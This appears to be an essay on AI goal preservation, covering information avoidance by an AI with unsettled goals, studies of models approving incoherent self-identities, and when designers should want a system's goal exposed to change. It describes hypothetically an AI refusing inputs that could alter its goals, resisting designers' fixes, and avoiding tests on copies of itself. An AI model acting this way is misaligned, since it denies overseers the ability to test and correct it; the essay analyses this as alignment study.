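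Avoidance could make this problem much worse. Suppose an AI with unsettled goals can read either the asthmatic man's diary or the memoir of a factory owner who is proud of ignoring complaints. If it is willing to read anything, it will read both, and the effect of the order may fade. But if it guards whatever goals it has and reads the diary first, it comes to care about the residents, predicts that the memoir would weaken this concern, and refuses to read it. If it reads the memoir first, it refuses the diary, so the file it happens to open first determines which of two opposite goals it ends up with.

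Letting the agent choose how to reflect doesn't settle which process it should use, because its present preferences about this may conflict or be mistaken. Asking what it would choose after reflecting doesn't settle this either. Carlsmith argues that many different processes, including brainwashing, can produce an agent that approves of the process it went through.

Some language models seem to approve of themselves with little scrutiny. *Incoherent ai identities can also be stable* tested five models by describing their identity in the system prompt and asking how much they would like to switch to various alternatives. Some of the descriptions contradicted themselves. In 36 of 48 setups, models with a self-contradictory identity rated it, on average, above every alternative, even though each coherent identity scored better overall than its contradictory version. This result came mostly from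 GPT-4o and Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, but it sometimes explained them away when they were in its own prompt, for instance by calling them productive. An agent's approval of its own goals is therefore weak evidence that they would survive a serious test.

Carlsmith allows that different ways of reflecting may still lead a person to many of the same values. Hardly any of her idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, for example. Where those selves disagree, he thinks she has to decide what to value and can't leave the choice to a hypothetical self. If he is right, an AI with unsettled goals that refuses to simulate the residents is partly deciding what its goals will be.

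### Entrenching a bad goal and protecting a good one

Suppose the factory's designers wanted paperclips made without harm to the neighbors, but gave the system a goal of only making paperclips. Vividly simulating the neighbors might have brought that goal closer to what the designers intended. By avoiding the simulation, the system preserves their mistake. It also has a reason to resist if the designers try to fix the goal themselves.

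If the designers had given the system a good goal, the same habit of avoidance would protect that goal from manipulative messages and anything else likely to corrupt it. But nobody would find out whether the goal could withstand such influences, and a single accidental upload might overturn it.

The system can't tell these cases apart by consulting its goal, because any change looks like a loss by that standard. Its designers can ask a different question. Let *g* be the chance that the goal is good, *b* the chance that the simulation would turn a bad goal into a good one, and *c* the chance that it would turn a good goal into a bad one. After the simulation, the chance that the goal is good is:

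*g*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *g*)*b*

This is higher than *g* only if *g* is below *b*/(*b* + *c*). Suppose *b* is 30% and *c* is 5%.

| Chance that the goal is good now | Chance that it is good after the simulation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 88.5% |

With these invented numbers, the designers should want the system to run the simulation unless they are more than about 86% sure its goal is good. The formula treats all bad goals as equally bad, and the designers may have little idea what *b* and *c* are. A simulation of the neighbors might well improve a goal that ignores them, while a hostile message would be much more likely to make a good goal worse.

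*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an experiment that shows a milder form of the same tradeoff. Researchers put short statements of values in the instructions of a coding agent that repeatedly improved a problem-solving program. When the agent could revise its values, those that had led to the best performance when fixed did worse, and those that had led to the worst did better. Fixing the values had therefore protected the good ones but also entrenched the bad ones. These values were good or bad only for performance, and the agents were not avoiding anything.

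Designers could also run the simulation on a copy of the system. If the copy's goal changed, they would learn that the original's goal was fragile, and could judge whether the change was an improvement before deciding what to do. But a system that guards its goal may not cooperate. If it expected the result to persuade its designers to rewrite its goal, it would have nearly as much reason to avoid the test as to avoid the simulation itself.
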